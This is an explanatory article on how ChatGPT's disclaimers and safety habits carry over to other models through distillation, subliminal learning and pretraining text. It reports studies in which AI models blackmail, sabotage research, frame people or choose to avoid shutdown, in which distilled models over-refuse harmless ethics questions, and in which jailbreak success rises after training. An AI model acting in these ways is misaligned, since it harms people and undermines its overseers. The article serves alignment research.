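Developers can avoid some of these losses by deleting only the disclaimer. "As an AI language model, I don't have personal experiences, but you can clean your car by rinsing it first" becomes useful advice without its opening. LMSYS's script already removed button labels from conversations this way. But the method fails when the disclaimer is the whole answer. If a user asks what the model had for breakfast, nothing remains after the cut, so someone has to write a replacement.

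Preference training offers another way. After supervised fine-tuning, Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using a method called direct preference optimisation. If a is the preferred answer and b the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log [p(a)/p₀(a)] − β log [p(b)/p₀(b)])

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The setting β, which was 0.1 for Zephyr, controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Training lowers the loss by making answer a more likely relative to answer b.

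If a and b give the same advice about cleaning a car and only b opens with the disclaimer, preferring a teaches the model to leave it out. For the question about a share price, the developer can instead prefer the honest statement to an invented figure. A phrase filter can't make this distinction, because it applies the same rule to both questions.

Developers have to choose the pairs with the disclaimer in mind, though. For Zephyr, GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. The researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. If GPT-4 tended to score answers with the disclaimer higher, this stage would have taught Zephyr to use it again after the filters had removed it.

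## What inherited disclaimers show about passing on alignment

ChatGPT's disclaimer was a by-product of alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Other models learned it by imitating ChatGPT. Developers also use imitation deliberately to make models safer, for example by fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's refusals. The copied disclaimer is a reason to doubt that this works well, because a model may learn the words of a safety habit without learning what made the habit useful.

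### Copying the words without the reason

A student model trained on ChatGPT's early answers can learn to write that it cannot browse the web, but those answers don't train it to check which tools it has.

Sometimes the teacher model's answer doesn't contain the real reason for it. "I don't have personal opinions" complied with OpenAI's policy against taking sides but gave a different reason, and a student model trained on that answer can only learn from the stated reason.

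In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how much it helps to include reasons in training examples. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average. They then fine-tuned the model on different sets of examples.

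| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

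To get the explanations, the researchers generated the answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. Examples of good behaviour without explanations helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice examples resembled the test much less, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, but they worked as well as the largest set.

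The advice examples differed in more than their explanations. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misaligned acts was 19%. The rewriting probably improved the answers in several ways, so it's hard to separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of good answers in general.

This evidence applies to copied disclaimers only indirectly, because Claude models wrote the training answers for another Claude model, and the tests measured actions in difficult situations, not stock sentences. But a disclaimer is even less informative than the training examples that barely worked. It usually shows a refusal or a hedge without explaining why that is right for the question.

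Different models can also learn different things from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec before fine-tuning the models to follow it. They found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents discussed. Likewise, two developers could fine-tune on the same ChatGPT refusals and get models that generalise from them differently.

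A sceptic could reply that an explanation is also just text, which a student model can copy as emptily as a disclaimer. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, provide some evidence for this. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Whether the model refused a request depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, whereas in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that distillation may be partly responsible, producing reasoning with "the form of deliberation without its full function".

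Other results show student models copying the form of reasoning without the benefit. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on a test but produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. The student's reasoning was about as long as its teacher's but much less effective. *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed the written reasoning from refusals used to train Qwen3-0.6B. The model's average on safety tests improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0% (lower is better), but its reasoning score fell by two points. The effect varied between models.

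Kutasov and colleagues considered a similar risk, that Claude would memorise its constitution without acting on it. They found that models that recalled the constitution better also did better on the blackmail test, so the training had taught them more than recitation. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Explanations can improve a student's behaviour, but developers need to check whether the improvement holds in situations that the training examples don't cover.

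### Whether safeguards survive distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It warned, without giving measurements, that models built this way were "unlikely to retain" safeguards.

Part of the warning is hard to dispute, because some safeguards are separate from the model, and a student trained on the model's answers doesn't get them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that V3 gave unsafe answers at a rate of around 5% with an external risk-control system and 15% without it. For R1, the rates were around 10% and more than 20%.

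The accused companies may also have collected few refusals. Anthropic says they mainly targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. A large set of coding answers is unlikely to teach a student model to refuse a request for a weapon. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to teach its models a kind of caution that Anthropic had not chosen.

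But students can inherit a teacher's caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that LLaMA's output became less toxic with more training on ChatGPT's answers. *Imprinting* (2026) compared students of teachers that tended to avoid harm with students of teachers that tended to accept it. With teachers from the Qwen3-32B family, all three student models improved on a general test of knowledge and reasoning and moved towards their teacher's tendency. Results for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B showed little difference between the students.

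Whether a student model becomes more or less safe depends partly on the safety training it already had. LLaMA was a base model, so it had none to lose. A chatbot that already refuses harmful requests can become less safe, even when its developer is trying to teach it another model's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chatbots on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They then measured how often new jailbreak prompts produced unsafe replies.

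| Student | Unsafe replies before training | After training on all of o1-mini's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher's rate was only 3.1%. The increase for Llama was not statistically significant, but the other two increases were. A judge model classified about a third of o1-mini's answers as borderline, including careful discussions of controversial history or unsafe role-play. Without these borderline answers, two students ended up safer than they had started. All three still got worse at mathematical word problems.

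Short refusals worked better here than thoughtful answers, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that reasons help. Claude's thoughtful answers explained why an act would be wrong, while many of o1-mini's showed how to discuss a dangerous subject without causing harm. A weaker model that learns from answers like o1-mini's may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop.

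Training can also reduce safety when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger chatbots into smaller ones using ordinary instructions. They trained the students with and without a chat template, but always tested them with it. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, attacks on the Gemma student succeeded 16% of the time before training, 19% after training without the template, and 51% after training with it. Training with the template raised the rates for the Llama and Qwen students by only four or five percentage points.

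Budathoki and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the format of the student's data. In their results, however, using the template in both the student's and the teacher's data seems to matter more, because Gemma's rate was only 18% when the student's data used it and the teacher's didn't. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, with the template but without a teacher, raised Gemma's rate to 53%, so the problem isn't specific to distillation.

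Training on written reasoning has had mixed effects on safety. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with matching ordinary chatbots. The distilled models' average safety score on adversarial prompts was 20%, compared with 80% for the chatbots. A separate group of models, fine-tuned on reasoning examples, refused too often. They declined 83% of short ethics questions asked without a jailbreak, compared with 0.5% for the chatbots. The change was smaller in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which tested six models distilled from R1. They were about 2% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content but gave somewhat fewer harmful responses.

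Developers can also include safety reasoning in the training data on purpose. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) gave teacher models prompts along with the relevant safety policies. They filtered the answers, deleted the policies, and trained student models on the remaining prompts and answers. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students.

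These students had learned to reason about safety, but training had not fully replaced their earlier behavior. When they did give unsafe answers, the answers were close to what their own base models would have written. Pathmanathan and Huang used this similarity to improve safety by generating eight answers to each prompt and choosing the one whose internal representation differed most from the base model's. On average, this reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but also somewhat reduced general ability.

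How often a behaviour appears in the teacher's answers probably matters too. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers refused almost every request that contained a hidden trigger, but students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this. Students that learned from the teachers' token probabilities could inherit much more. The paper concludes that broad properties survive training on text better than rare, conditional ones. A disclaimer that ChatGPT used on many subjects would be easier to inherit than its refusal of one unusual and dangerous request.

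Developers can sometimes pass on a teacher model's safety without its excess caution. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student became safer without learning to refuse them. *SafeSteer* counted refusals with a list of phrases, and also used a judge model for the teacher because the list missed some refusals and flagged some answers that weren't refusals. Whether a student still says "I'm sorry" does not reliably show whether it has kept its teacher's safeguards.

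### Traits that a phrase filter cannot find

Developers can filter out many disclaimers because they know roughly which words to look for. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from training data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in five steps:

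1. They wrote a system prompt telling a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as wolves.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded any answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 answers.
4. They fine-tuned a student, which started as the same model, on those numbers without the prompt about the animal.
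5. They gave the student 50 prompts such as "What is your favorite animal?" and collected 100 answers to each.

Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The original study used OpenAI's models, and Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that students mentioned owls more than 60% of the time, against about 12% in the comparison. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that such a student also brings up owls when answering everyday questions.

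Training on thousands of number sequences might change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference. To check this, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) trained a control student on sequences that the same teacher generated without the animal prompt. If the other student favours the animal more than the control does, the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

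A phrase filter can't detect the trait because no single example contains it. To use invented figures, suppose the teacher normally chooses 7 as its next digit 10% of the time, and the animal prompt raises this to 11%. A 7 that the prompt caused looks the same as any other 7, and deleting every 7 would leave similar small changes in the other digits. A developer could look for the pattern by comparing the whole dataset with numbers from an unprompted teacher. But someone who downloads a dataset may not know which model wrote it, let alone have numbers from that model without the prompt.

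The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let θ be the base model's parameters, and suppose that the teacher's are θ + δ, where δ is a small change that gives it the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the parameters affect the model's outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jδ. If the student starts at θ and takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

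ηJᵀJδ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore either moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move it at all, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. A student with a different base model has a different J, so matching the same numbers may require unrelated changes to its parameters. The calculation only makes the effect plausible, because real training takes many steps and the teacher in the experiment got its trait from a prompt, not from altered parameters. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear.

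Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The preference for wolves was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on the name in the system prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time had "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" in its system prompt during both training and testing. When tested without a system prompt, it named wolves 12.9% of the time. When the prompt called the student ChatGPT in both stages, the highest rate was 97.9%. Most of the effect came from changes in how the model processed the name, so a test with a different system prompt could miss the trait.

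These results don't establish that every case depends on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Other studies have found subliminal transfer of traits more serious than a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), unsafe behaviour passed to student models through filtered data. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and 20.0 in another, with large differences between training runs.

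*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a teacher model that became much more cheerful as a conversation went on. The student models trained on its answers learned this habit from single exchanges, which can't show a change over time. The teacher also had not described the habit in its answers to ordinary questions, so reading the data would not have revealed it.

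Subliminal learning probably explains little of what other companies' models picked up from ChatGPT. Vicuna, for example, was built on LLaMA, so it did not share a base model with ChatGPT. The risk is greater when a company trains a new version of its own model on an earlier version's answers, or when one model is trained on the answers of another built on the same open model. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) recommends testing models trained in these ways with adversarial prompts, even if the training data looks harmless.

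### The assistant character as an inheritance

The disclaimer also describes a character, an AI that is polite and helpful but has no feelings or opinions. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that developers had left this character badly underspecified. According to one commenter's summary of the argument, models filled in part of the character from whatever people wrote about how language models behave. If this is right, ChatGPT's published disclaimers helped teach later models what an AI assistant is.

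Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay *the void* but disagreed that discussing possible future alignment problems substantially affects models. Another commenter accepted that later training puts far more pressure on behaviour than pretraining text does, but argued that many different characters, including deceptive ones, could behave well throughout that training, and that the pretraining text might influence which of them the model ends up with.

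Kind (2025) objected in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people also switch between characters, as improvising actors do. The objection weakens the contrast between models and people but doesn't affect the claim about pretraining text.

Researchers can test that claim by changing the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their pretraining data contained about AI. For two of them, they added documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

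| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents covered situations like those in the article questions, so the textbook questions are the better test of whether the effect generalises. The positive documents helped on both sets, but the negative ones made no difference on the textbook questions.

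Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given positive documents. The model given negative documents chose it less often than the ordinary model did. This partly supports Hubinger's doubt, although adding negative documents only late in pretraining caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

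Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than carrying out a long task. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers could not afford to repeat each training run. The models' later safety training mostly addressed misuse, such as toxic content, so training aimed at deception or power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

Kutasov and colleagues found similar effects in larger models. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in their fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think a model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

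If some of Claude's good behaviour depends on its name, developers who train a model on Claude's answers might weaken that behaviour when they teach the model to use its own name instead. The experiment doesn't test this, because it changed the name in a story given to Claude and did not train another model.

None of these studies isolates the disclaimer. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including science fiction about hostile machines and ordinary discussion of AI. A narrower experiment could remove only published chatbot answers, then compare the resulting models' behavior with their self-descriptions. It might show that sentences such as "I don't have feelings" change only a model's self-description.
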